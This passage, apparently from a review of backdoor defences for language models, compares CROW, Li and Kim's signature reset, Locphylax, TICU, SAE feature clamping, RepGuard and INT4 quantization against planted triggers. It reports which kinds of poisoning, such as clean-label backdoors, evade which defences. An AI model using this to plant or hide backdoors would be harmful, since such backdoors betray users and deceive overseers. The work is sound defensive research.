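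Without the disturbance of the token vectors, CROW left ASR at 49% instead of 20% for the BadNets refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, and at 13% instead of 0.5% for VPI. CROW also worked on two backdoors triggered by the topic "Joe Biden" rather than an inserted phrase. It lowered their ASR from 38% to 0.6% and from 89% to 3.5%, so its success isn't limited to BackdoorLLM's three strings. Min and colleagues didn't test jailbreak backdoors.

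CROW can run without knowledge of the trigger, but its strength setting, $\alpha$, is harder to choose without that knowledge. Min and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5.5 for insults and code injection and to 11 for refusal, so a defender would have to know the kind of backdoor to choose between these values. They also report that raising $\alpha$ by 1 lowers the attack success rate of the BadNets refusal backdoor from 20% to below 3%, but a defender would need the trigger to see that the increase was necessary.

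### Li and Kim: planting backdoors to find the weights that carry them

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, first tested which weight changes hold a backdoor. They poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, then reversed some of the resulting weight changes. Reversing the changes to the attention heads left the backdoor working. Reversing the changes to the MLPs removed it, but only when they did so in at least 12 consecutive layers. Moving the MLP changes to different layers didn't stop the backdoor.

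Yu and colleagues weakened backdoors in the same model by switching off 32 attention heads. This is compatible with Li and Kim's result, because a head with unchanged weights can still pass on a signal that a changed MLP produced. The heads that Yu and colleagues switched off carry the effect of the stored change that Li and Kim located.

Since the backdoor has so many copies, Li and Kim look for the kind of MLP unit that any backdoor training tends to change. They make six pairs of models from the suspect model. They train both models in a pair on the same 500 clean examples, and train one of them on poisoned copies of those examples as well. Each pair has a different trigger and target. The difference between the two models' weights, $\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{bd}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$, estimates what the planted backdoor changed. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is present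 in both and largely cancels, so the method needs no clean reference model.

Each MLP unit $j$ then gets a score over the $N$ pairs:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

The first term is the average size of the change in that unit, and the second measures how often different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim call the highest-scoring units the backdoor signature. In Llama-2-7B, they reset 3% of the MLP units to random values. If the backdoor is in a LoRA correction, they instead set 35% of the correction's MLP units to zero. They then fine-tune on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage this causes.

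The table gives triggered ASR in per cent, averaged over the five attacks. Three columns are for full fine-tuning and two are for LoRA.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | Full, clean fine-tuning | Full, CROW | Full, Li and Kim | LoRA, clean fine-tuning | LoRA, Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 28.16 | 29.16 | 8.66 | 2.10 | 10.22 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-13B, insult | 52.37 | 52.18 | 24.47 | 3.20 | 25.46 | 3.49 |
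| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 82.01 | 82.66 | 51.40 | 6.67 | 52.34 | 10.76 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 87.75 | 87.82 | 68.43 | 26.46 | 69.88 | 12.94 |

(These are the means of the individual results, and a few differ slightly from the averages that Li and Kim print.)

The most complete utility measurements cover Llama-2 models with the BadNets insult backdoor. Full fine-tuning raised the 7B model's MT-Bench score from 3.52 to 5.68, compared with 6.27 for the unpoisoned model. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 13.6% to 17.6% with full fine-tuning and to 20.9% with the LoRA version, compared with 23.0% for the unpoisoned model.

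CROW does much worse here than in its own paper. Li and Kim attribute part of its original success to its learning rate of $10^{-3}$, five to ten times the usual value for LoRA. They write that CROW becomes much weaker at normal rates, and that plain fine-tuning at CROW's rate also lowers ASR significantly, but they give no figures for that control. Their main comparison also switches CROW from LoRA to full fine-tuning at a rate of $10^{-5}$, so CROW may have trained too little there.

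The consistency loss does seem to contribute something. In the same table, with the same data and learning rate, clean fine-tuning leaves the refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B at 83% ASR, while CROW lowers it to 51%. But CROW's effect depends heavily on how hard the defender trains, and the learning rate, like $\alpha$, is difficult to choose without seeing triggered ASR.

Li and Kim's comparison isn't entirely even. They describe every method as having 200 clean examples, but only the final fine-tuning uses that few. Building the signature takes six more sets of 500 examples and twelve training runs.

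The evidence for a common signature is also weaker than the method's name suggests. When Li and Kim scored units only by the size of the change, the attack success rate for the BadNets refusal backdoor was 10.3%, nearly the same as the 10.7% with both terms. Scoring only by agreement between backdoors left it at 77%. The method mostly finds units that poisoned training changes a lot, and the agreement term adds about half a point of utility.

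In Mistral-7B, the backdoor depends on attention heads as well as MLPs. Li and Kim had to suppress eight heads and 40% of the MLP units to reduce ASR from 100% to 8%. With only two heads suppressed, ASR was still 53%.

### Locphylax: making an unknown backdoor answer like a known one

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plants backdoors in the suspect model, but uses them to change what the unknown trigger does. In one experiment, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", made a sentiment classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers with "Aha". The defenders planted two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both with the answer "What can I say". The last-layer hidden states for all three triggers then formed one cluster, although the defenders had never used the attacker's trigger in training.

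According to *Backdoor Collapse*, the new answer overwrites the old one, so the attacker's trigger also starts to produce "What can I say". This overwriting is more interesting than the clustering, which is less surprising given the shared answer. The last layer's hidden state determines the next word, so prompts that lead to the same answer should have similar hidden states there.

A clustering loss strengthens this effect. It brings the hidden states of the two planted triggers closer to their own average and to each other's. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the mean squared distances from them, the loss in the paper simplifies to

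$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = 2\left(V_1 + V_2 + \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2\right).$$

Locphylax adds this term to the ordinary loss on clean examples and on both sets of planted examples. The unknown trigger doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing forces it into the cluster. The defence therefore works only if the overwriting happens by itself.

In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give correct answers to prompts with the planted triggers, while also training on clean prompts. If the unknown trigger now acts like the planted ones, this should remove its effect too. The defender needs the model's weights and a clean subset of the task's training data, but doesn't need a clean model or any information about the attacker's trigger or target.

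The table shows results for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, averaged over three triggers: a single word, a phrase and a passage from Shakespeare. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect weights with those of a clean model. PDB also plants a defensive backdoor.

| Model | ASR, no defence | Clean fine-tuning | PDB | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax | Clean accuracy, before and after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
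| Mistral-7B | 95.60 | 41.47 | 39.87 | 18.73 | 5.88 | 93.45 → 94.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.31 | 90.29 | 18.13 | 27.49 | 2.92 | 95.10 → 95.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33 | 89.58 | 39.00 | 9.42 | 4.42 | 94.27 → 94.38 |

The abstract gives an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but this equals the mean of the three Locphylax values in this table, so it seems to come from SST-2 alone. The paper also reports similarly low ASRs, between 0% and 8.25%, for backdoors that attackers installed by editing weights or poisoning human feedback. The defended models' average score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, was slightly higher than that of the undefended models.

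The best evidence that the unknown backdoor joins the planted ones comes from disabling attention heads. Before the defence, the unknown trigger in Qwen2.5 depended most on attention in layer 18, and disabling one head there lowered its ASR by about 40%. After planting, both the unknown trigger and the planted ones depended most on attention in layer 4, and disabling one head there lowered the unknown trigger's ASR by 94% on average.

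In another test, the attacker's model refused before giving the harmful answer. Locphylax lowered ASR to zero from 96% in Mistral and 100% in Qwen2.5. But the test had only 26 prompts. Fine-Mixing also reached zero in Qwen2.5, as did distillation, which trains the suspect model to imitate another one.

Locphylax could fail in a way that ASR doesn't measure. Its first stage deliberately makes the model respond to the attacker's trigger with a new answer, and its second stage is supposed to restore the correct one. If the second stage failed, the trigger might still produce the new answer, "What can I say", which wouldn't count towards the attacker's ASR. Accuracy on triggered reviews would reveal this failure, but the table reports accuracy only on clean reviews.

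### Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) call this kind of hidden failure trigger shifting. They trace it to gradient ascent, a common way of making a model forget, which here trains the model to be less likely to give the attacker's label to triggered texts.

For a classifier, let $z_k$ be the score the model gives class $k$ before it turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $a$ is the attacker's label, the loss on a triggered text is $-\log p_a$. The slope of this loss with respect to $z_a$ is $p_a - 1$, which is negative, and its slope with respect to every other score $z_k$ is $p_k$, which is positive.

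Increasing the loss therefore lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises the scores of all the other labels, with the largest increase for the most likely of them. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label every article "Business". After gradient ascent, the classifier might label every triggered article "World" instead. The ASR for "Business" would then be zero, but the trigger would still determine the label.

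TICU instead trains the model to treat a text the same way with and without the trigger. For a clean text $x$ and its triggered copy $x^t$, let $p$ and $q$ be the two sets of output probabilities and $h(x)$ and $h(x^t)$ the hidden states. The loss, averaged over the training texts, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TICU}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\left[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right] + \lambda_2\left[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\right] + \lambda_3\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

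The first term preserves accuracy on clean texts. The next two make the outputs and the hidden states match, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ close to the original $\theta_0$. If the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then by Pinsker's inequality no label's probability differs by more than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is 10 percentage points for $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

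The word "contrastive" is slightly misleading, because contrastive training usually pulls matching pairs together and pushes unrelated examples apart, but TICU has only matching pairs. Without the other loss terms, the model could minimise the matching losses by giving every text the same representation. The clean classification loss prevents this because it requires the model to tell the classes apart.

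TICU needs triggered copies, so the defender must know the trigger, reconstruct it or at least sample from a set of candidates that includes something close to it. Chapagain and colleagues state this assumption and say their argument gives no guarantee for triggers outside the set. TICU is therefore closer to OSFT than to the four methods above. The experiments cover only classifiers, on film reviews, hate speech and news topics, using models from the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT to 7-billion-parameter language models. Chapagain and colleagues report better accuracy on triggered texts and less trigger shifting than with other unlearning methods, with limited loss of clean accuracy.

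### Does removing one backdoor remove others?

Li and Kim's method and Locphylax both work only if what a defender learns from planted backdoors carries over to an unknown one. Bouger and colleagues found support for this in their unlearning experiments, which showed transfer between triggers. But the effect can be incomplete, since defensive fine-tuning erased only about 56% of the original backdoors in an August 2026 study of AI agents.

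Li and Kim tested the limits in Llama-2-7B by building a signature for the BadNets insult backdoor and using it against other attacks. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered inputs, in per cent.

| Unknown backdoor | No defence | Signature made for this attack | Signature made for BadNets insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, insult | 13.68 | 1.01 | 3.09 |
| Sleeper, insult | 4.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
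| MTBA, insult | 3.52 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| CTBA, insult | 60.00 | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| BadNets, refusal | 98.84 | 7.54 | 84.26 |

Li and Kim conclude that a signature works across attacks with the same behaviour but not across behaviours. The evidence that it works across attacks comes mainly from CTBA, because the other three insult attacks rarely succeeded even without a defence. The signature clearly failed on refusal, even though the trigger was the same as in the BadNets insult attack. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on what the backdoor does than on which words activate it.

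This weakens the claim in the paper's title that the method needs no prior knowledge. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's response is "You are stupid!" and the planted responses are "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't choose such close matches.

Locphylax seems to transfer more widely, because its planted answer, "What can I say", has little in common with the harmful answers the method removed. This contrast may come from how the two methods use planted backdoors. Li and Kim reset particular units, which works only if the unknown backdoor depends on the same units. Locphylax only needs the planted answer to replace the attacker's answer, wherever the model stores it. However, Locphylax also trains on clean data from the affected task, so the defender knows where the backdoor is likely to appear. The fairest comparison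 would test both methods on the same poisoned models with the same planted backdoors, and vary how closely the planted behaviour resembles the attacker's.

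## Why do representation defences stop some backdoors and miss others?

How well a defence works may depend on both what the backdoor does and how the attacker labelled the poisoned training examples. Most results so far come from dirty-label poisoning, where the attacker changes the answers. In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues (a different group from the Zeng, Sun and colleagues who built BEEAR) also tested defences on clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned examples keep their correct answers. Defences that worked well on one kind of poisoning mostly failed on the other.

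### Four defences on two kinds of poisoning

The researchers poisoned three models by LoRA fine-tuning on three datasets: AG News (news articles sorted by topic), SST-2 (film reviews sorted by sentiment) and LLM-LAT (safety-related instructions). The trigger was a rare token, a natural phrase or a sentence style. Each trigger had a dirty-label and a clean-label version on every dataset, giving 18 backdoors per model.

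Four defences were tested. BEEAR trains the model to resist an artificial trigger signal, CROW penalises abrupt changes between layers, and RepGuard masks suspicious features during training. DeCE (deceptive cross-entropy), which comes from work on code models, replaces the usual training loss. The table gives triggered ASR in per cent, averaged over nine backdoors per column.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, dirty | Llama-3.1-8B, clean | Qwen2.5-7B, dirty | Qwen2.5-7B, clean | Gemma-2-9B, dirty | Gemma-2-9B, clean |
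|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 13.9 | 88.3 |
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 | 10.1 | 86.3 | 13.3 | 89.1 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 | 87.0 | 22.4 | 89.6 | 26.8 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 | 51.8 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 60.9 |

(These are the means of the individual results. Some of the averages that the paper prints for Qwen and Gemma are up to 2.2 points lower.)

Without a defence, the averages are 97.7% for dirty-label and 94.8% for clean-label backdoors. The paper repeats the same underlying figures for all three models. These figures nearly match those a later table gives separately for Gemma, except that the dirty-label and clean-label values for LLM-LAT seem to be swapped.

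This makes some individual comparisons misleading. RepGuard leaves Llama's dirty-label LLM-LAT backdoor with the rare token at 80.4%, which is well above Llama's own undefended rate of 61.2% but slightly below the shared figure of 82.4%. The main pattern still holds with Llama's own figures, because its averages are 90.5% and 92.6%, and each of the first three defences does at least 60 points better on one kind of poisoning than on the other.

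Results from other tests differ on how well CROW handles ordinary backdoors. *Defusing the Trigger* (2026) reports an average ASR of 11.8% with CROW and 10.6% with BEEAR over 36 combinations of model, attack and task, compared with 96.9% without a defence. Those figures are close to the dirty-label results above. In the same test, both methods lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 85.4% to about 81%.

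However, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that CROW left ASR at 74.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 99.9% on Gemma-2-9B-IT, two of the models in the table. The paper attributes this to LoRA storing the backdoor in directions that CROW doesn't reach. But Zeng and colleagues also used LoRA and got 10% and 13%. Different settings may explain more of the gap, because Li and Kim found that CROW depends heavily on the learning rate. Zeng and colleagues don't give the settings for any of the four defences.

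### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

To explain the pattern, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean model with a poisoned one on the same texts with and without the trigger. For each case they computed a margin $g$, the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the correct label. A positive margin means the model scores the attacker's label higher.

| | Clean text | Triggered text |
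|---|---|---|
| Clean model | $g_{CC}$ | $g_{CT}$ |
| Poisoned model | $g_{PC}$ | $g_{PT}$ |

The total shift from a clean model on clean text to a poisoned model on triggered text then splits into three terms:

$$g_{PT}-g_{CC} = (g_{CT}-g_{CC}) + (g_{PC}-g_{CC}) + I,$$

$$I = (g_{PT}-g_{PC})-(g_{CT}-g_{CC}).$$

The difference $g_{CT}-g_{CC}$ is the trigger's effect on a clean model, and $g_{PC}-g_{CC}$ is the poisoned weights' effect on clean text. The interaction effect $I$ measures how much greater the trigger's effect is in the poisoned model than in the clean one.

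Suppose the attacker wants negative film reviews labelled "positive". The margin is the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". On one such review, the clean model has a margin of $-8$ without the trigger and $-7.5$ with it, while the poisoned model has $-7$ without the trigger and $+11$ with it. The total shift, from the clean model without the trigger to the poisoned model with it, is 19 points. The trigger alone accounts for 0.5 and the weights alone for 1, so the interaction is $19 - 0.5 - 1 = 17.5$, or 92% of the total. In the poisoned model, "negative" is about 1,100 times as likely as "positive" without the trigger, and "positive" is about 60,000 times as likely as "negative" with it.

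The measured values for Gemma's dirty-label backdoors on AG News look similar.

| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger alone | Weights alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 (97.0%) |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 (89.1%) |

These high percentages mostly follow from how backdoors are designed. An attacker wants the poisoned model to behave normally on clean text, which keeps $g_{PC}$ near $g_{CC}$. The trigger usually means nothing to a clean model, which keeps $g_{CT}$ near $g_{CC}$. If the attack also succeeds, nearly the whole shift has to be interaction. That should hold for clean-label backdoors as well, so the features that produce the interaction, rather than its size, must explain why defences perform differently against the two kinds of poisoning.

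For that purpose, the four-way comparison improves on the SAE study that Mahmoud and colleagues released two months earlier, which compared the two models only on triggered prompts. Running the poisoned model on clean text as well separates features that respond to the trigger from those that fine-tuning makes more active on every text.

### Four types of features

Zeng and colleagues estimate how much SAE feature $i$ contributes to the margin as

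$$\text{Attr}_i = z_i\,(d_i \cdot u),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and $u$ is the output direction that favours the target label over the correct one. For each backdoor they kept about 60 features whose contribution changed most between the clean model on clean text and the poisoned model on triggered text. They then sorted these features by their average activation in the four conditions. The table shows one feature of each type from Gemma.

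| Feature | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, triggered text | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, triggered text | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | Interaction |
| f22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | Suppressed |
| f70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | Mixed |
| f837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | Weight-modified |

The interaction feature is almost inactive unless the trigger is present and the weights are poisoned. The suppressed feature is active until the backdoor switches it off under those same conditions, and it probably supports the correct label. Poisoned training raises the activation of the weight-modified feature whether or not the trigger is present. The mixed feature is active on all texts, and its activation roughly doubles when the backdoor fires.

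"Mixed" is the category for features that fit none of the other rules. A feature counts as interaction if its activation on triggered text in the poisoned model is more than twice its activation in every other condition, plus a small allowance. Feature f70759 just misses that threshold, but it would count as interaction with a factor of 1.5, which the researchers also tried.

The formula for $\text{Attr}_i$ also measures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. If a feature carries a signal like the French trigger's, which only the last layer converts into French words, its $\text{Attr}_i$ would be almost zero.

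Over all 54 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and labelling, the selected features divide as follows, in per cent.

| Poisoning | Interaction | Suppressed | Mixed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 47.0 | 25.5 | 19.3 | 8.3 |
| Clean-label | 20.8 | 20.9 | 45.9 | 12.3 |

Interaction features are the largest group in all 27 dirty-label cases, and mixed features are the largest in all 27 clean-label ones.

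Mixed features, like overlapping directions, make a backdoor hard to isolate because ordinary text activates them too. Deleting f117312 would change almost nothing on a clean prompt, where its activation is 0.4, but deleting f70759 would also remove the 28.7 units of activation that the poisoned model has on clean text. Mixed features are also harder to detect for a defence that searches for something abnormal, because the trigger strengthens a feature that is already active instead of activating a new one.

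*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) suggests why correct labels might lead to this. In a dirty-label example, words such as "boring" and "abysmal" point to a negative review while the label is "positive", so only the trigger can explain the label. In a clean-label example, the ordinary words already predict the label, so the model can get it right without using the trigger. The study found that clean-label attacks needed at least 25 times as many poisoned examples to reach a comparable ASR. It didn't examine features, but a model that learns the trigger as one more sign of a positive review could plausibly represent it with the features it already uses for praise.

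The amount of poisoned data is another possible confounder. Zeng and colleagues don't state the poisoning rates. If they used many more poisoned examples for the clean-label backdoors, the extra training could itself have made these backdoors harder to remove.

### Does the explanation fit the results?

Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CROW assume a separable backdoor signal, which suits interaction features, while RepGuard and DeCE reshape representations in a way that suits entangled features. They conclude that the failures are "structural rather than methodological". This fits the broad results for BEEAR, CROW and RepGuard, but not those for DeCE. By their argument, DeCE should do better on clean-label backdoors, but it does slightly worse on them in all three models.

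RepGuard's results on clean-label backdoors also don't fit the explanation that its strength is handling entangled features. If that were so, RepGuard should do better when more features are mixed, but it does worse. On Llama's three AG News backdoors, 26, 31 and 38 of the 60 selected features are mixed, and RepGuard leaves ASR at 28.6%, 31.9% and 36.4%, respectively. SST-2 shows the same trend. Trigger type may obscure a benefit, since style triggers have the most mixed features here and are also generally the hardest for all four defences. Three backdoors per dataset are too few to separate the effect of trigger type from that of mixed features.

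The exact proportions of the feature types are doubtful too. For Llama's nine dirty-label backdoors, the paper reports that interaction features make up 80.8% of the top 40 features per backdoor (about 291 features in total) and 48.7% of the top 60 (about 258). If both selections used the same ranking, the count could not fall, because the top 60 include the top 40. The two figures may come from different SAEs, but the paper presents them as differing only in the number of features selected.

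The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Dirty-label poisoning gives more interaction features, and clean-label poisoning gives more mixed ones, in every variation the researchers tried of the thresholds, the number of features and the SAE. But the gap in interaction features is 6 percentage points in one Gemma test and almost 99 in one Llama test.

### Clamping the suspicious features

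Zeng and colleagues then tried to repair the models by setting suspicious features back to the values they have in a reference model. They call this clamping. To choose the features, they compare a small set of clean texts with the inputs that the defender wants to protect, and score each feature by

$$s_i = \frac{\lvert\mu_i^{\text{sus}}-\mu_i^{\text{cal}}\rvert}{\sigma_i^{\text{cal}}+\epsilon}.$$

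Here $\mu_i^{\text{sus}}$ is the feature's average activation on the inputs to be protected, $\mu_i^{\text{cal}}$ and $\sigma_i^{\text{cal}}$ are its average and standard deviation on the clean texts, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the set $S$ of features with the highest scores, clamping changes the hidden state to

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\right)d_i,$$

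where $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the activation in the reference model.

The edit changes only these features, so it avoids the distortion that SAEs trained without triggers caused when Antoun and colleagues continued the model's computation from the SAE's reconstruction. Unlike deletion, clamping can also keep a feature's ordinary activity and restore a feature that the backdoor switched off. If the reference values are the clean model's averages on triggered text, clamping lowers f70759 from 52.9 to 26.1 instead of removing it, and raises f22694 from 0 to 14.9.

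The reference was either the original pretrained model or a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. The table gives triggered ASR (%) after clamping, averaged over nine backdoors per column.

| Model | Pretrained reference, dirty | Pretrained reference, clean | Fine-tuned reference, dirty | Fine-tuned reference, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
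| Gemma-2-9B | 4.1 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

These results are by far the most even across the two kinds of poisoning. The hardest cases were in the safety dataset, where clamping to the pretrained reference model left Gemma's three clean-label backdoors at 22% to 28%. With the fine-tuned reference, no backdoor exceeded 15.4%. Compared with an unpoisoned model, accuracy on clean text was at most 4.1 points lower with the pretrained reference and at most 0.8 points lower with the fine-tuned one.

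The fine-tuned reference gives better results but has little practical use, because a defender who already has a clean model for the task can use that model instead. It also makes the results harder to interpret. Clamping more features brings the hidden state closer to the reference model's, so a large enough edit would remove any backdoor by reproducing the clean model's behaviour. The researchers don't report how many features they clamped, or what happens when they clamp the same number of random features.

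Clamping to the pretrained model is more realistic, because the model from which a checkpoint was fine-tuned is often public. The defender also needs full access to the suspect model, a set of clean texts and an SAE trained for that model family. The experiments used public SAEs for all three models.

In principle, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, but the inputs to be protected must contain enough triggered prompts to move the averages. Suppose f117312 has a standard deviation of 1 on clean text. If every input contains the trigger, its score is nearly 14. If one input in a hundred does, the score is about 0.14, and any difference in topic between the two sets of texts could hide it. A mixed feature is even harder to find. If f70759 had a standard deviation of 10, it would score only 2.4 even if every input contained the trigger. The paper doesn't report what share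 of the inputs contained a trigger.

Choosing the strength of the intervention raises the same difficulty. For each method, the researchers report the lowest attack success rate they achieved with little loss of accuracy. Finding the strength that achieves this requires triggered prompts, so a defender without the trigger should expect a smaller reduction.

Even so, clamping shows that SAE features capture enough of a clean-label backdoor that clamping them suppresses it. It doesn't test the four-type explanation, because the researchers chose the clamped features by a different method and don't report their types. Clamping only the interaction features, then only the mixed ones, would test that explanation directly.

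### The conflict over RepGuard

*RepGuard* claims an average reduction in attack success rate (ASR) of nearly 80% on targeted-refusal and jailbreak backdoors. In the cross-test, however, RepGuard barely affects dirty-label backdoors. On LLM-LAT, the dataset closest to the refusal and jailbreak tasks, it leaves dirty-label ASR between 74% and 88% across the three models.

The kind of poisoning could account for the difference. In the cross-test, RepGuard's reductions for clean-label backdoors were 68% on Llama, 72% on Gemma and 76% on Qwen, close to the original claim. If the original tests also used clean-label backdoors, the two papers' results would be consistent. This is possible in principle, because a refusal backdoor is clean-label when the triggered training prompts are ones the model should refuse anyway. But the names of the two tasks match those in BackdoorLLM, whose attacks are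 dirty-label. The RepGuard abstract specifies only that there were four types of attack. If those attacks came from BackdoorLLM, the results conflict directly.

The outputs also differ. A refusal or jailbreak backdoor produces whole sentences, while Zeng and colleagues describe their tests as "classification-style". RepGuard looks for suspicious features partly by their local consistency, so a long fixed refusal might give it more to detect than a single label. But this wouldn't explain success against jailbreaks, which have no fixed output.

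A poor reimplementation of RepGuard is less likely than usual, because its lead author, Chenxu Niu, is the second author of the cross-test, and Yunpeng Li worked on both. The wrong settings could still have made RepGuard fail, and the cross-test doesn't report the settings it used. An error in the tables is also conceivable, since the dirty-label and clean-label values in the undefended LLM-LAT rates seem to be swapped. If the RepGuard values were swapped too, most of the conflict would disappear, but the cross-test's text and its whole explanation follow the values as printed.

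We can't reconcile the abstract's claim with the cross-test without knowing which type of poisoning the claim is based on and which RepGuard settings the cross-test used. Running the same RepGuard implementation on dirty-label and clean-label versions of one refusal backdoor would show whether the poisoning type explains the difference. Until someone does that, a company that expects dirty-label poisoning has little reason to rely on RepGuard alone.

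## Does quantizing the weights weaken a backdoor?

The defences discussed so far require the defender to analyse hidden states, train the model or both, but quantization requires neither. Many users already quantize models to fit them into less memory, so if rounding the weights also removed backdoors, they would get the protection without extra work.

### Rounding weights to sixteen levels

Developers usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits. INT4 quantization replaces it with a whole number from −8 to 7, which needs only four bits, and a step size $s$ that a group of weights shares. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cuts the weights from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, plus a little for the step sizes. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, give a general formula, which for four bits becomes

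$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\,-8,\,7\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max\lvert w\rvert}{7}.$$

The clamp keeps the whole number within the allowed range. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.70, −0.32 and 0.06. The largest is 0.70, so the step is 0.1. Dividing by the step gives 7, −3.2 and 0.6, which round to 7, −3 and 1, so the model computes with 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. The errors are 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and no error can exceed half a step. INT8 works the same way with 256 levels, while NF4 and FP4, two other 4-bit formats, space their 16 levels unevenly.

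### Is a backdoor more fragile than the rest of the model?

*CleanGen* describes quantization as a possible defence because coarser computation may counteract functions that poisoning added. A model learns a backdoor from relatively few examples, so the link between trigger and target might depend on small weight changes that rounding disturbs.

*CleanGen* credits the quantization defence to a 2019 paper on image classifiers, *QuSecNets* by Khalid and colleagues, as do Min and colleagues. But according to its title, that paper is about defending against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool an ordinary model. A backdoor is in the weights, so success against adversarial attacks would be weak evidence that quantization removes backdoors.

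There is also a simple reason to expect the opposite. Quantization methods aim to preserve the model's performance, as Seo, Park and Park (2026) note in *ReQOR*. The backdoor is part of what the model computes, and the rounding formula treats the weights that carry it like any others. If $e_i$ is the rounding error of weight $w_i$ and $x_i$ is its input, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,Q(w_i) = \sum_i x_i w_i + \sum_i x_i e_i.$$

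The first sum is the original output, including the backdoor's contribution, and the second is noise. Suppose poisoned training added 0.01 to each of 4,096 weights that feed one output, and every input is 1. The backdoor then contributes about 41. With a quantization step of 0.1, the rounding errors lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and have a standard deviation of about 0.029. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.029 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 1.8$. Each change is only a tenth of a step, but the backdoor survives because the changes add up and the errors mostly cancel.

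Real weight changes are less neatly aligned than those in the calculation. A backdoor that depends on few weights, or barely outweighs the model's normal answer, would be easier to disrupt. The calculation shows only that a backdoor isn't fragile just because its weight changes are small.

### The INT4 results in *CleanGen* and CROW

*CleanGen* tests INT4 quantization as a baseline defence against five backdoors. These include two versions of VPI, one that slants the model's opinions and one that inserts code. AutoPoison makes the model favour a particular brand, and Chat Backdoor makes it produce harmful answers. The table gives ASR in per cent, and MT-Bench measures helpfulness without the trigger.

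| Backdoor | ASR, no defence | ASR, INT4 | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI, slanted opinions | 35 | 38 | 5.08 | 4.56 |
| VPI, code injection | 45 | 52 | 5.02 | 4.49 |
| AutoPoison | 20 | 14 | 6.10 | 5.97 |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | 65 | 86 | 6.31 | 6.13 |
| Chat Backdoor, single turn | 77 | 62 | 5.81 | 5.69 |

Quantization lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for two backdoors and raised it for three, and the average rose from 48% to 50%. The largest change, from 65% to 86%, may have little to do with rounding. ASR on the same backdoor was 85% with speculative decoding, which speeds up generation and is meant to leave the model's output probabilities unchanged. Helpfulness fell in all five cases, by 0.12 to 0.53 points, so users would have had slightly less helpful models without consistent protection.

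Min and colleagues followed *CleanGen*'s approach when they tested INT4 as a baseline for CROW. Each cell below gives triggered ASR in per cent before and after quantization, and the last row gives average MT-Bench scores.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, insult | Llama-2-13B, insult | Mistral-7B, insult | Llama-2-7B, refusal | Llama-2-13B, refusal | Mistral-7B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
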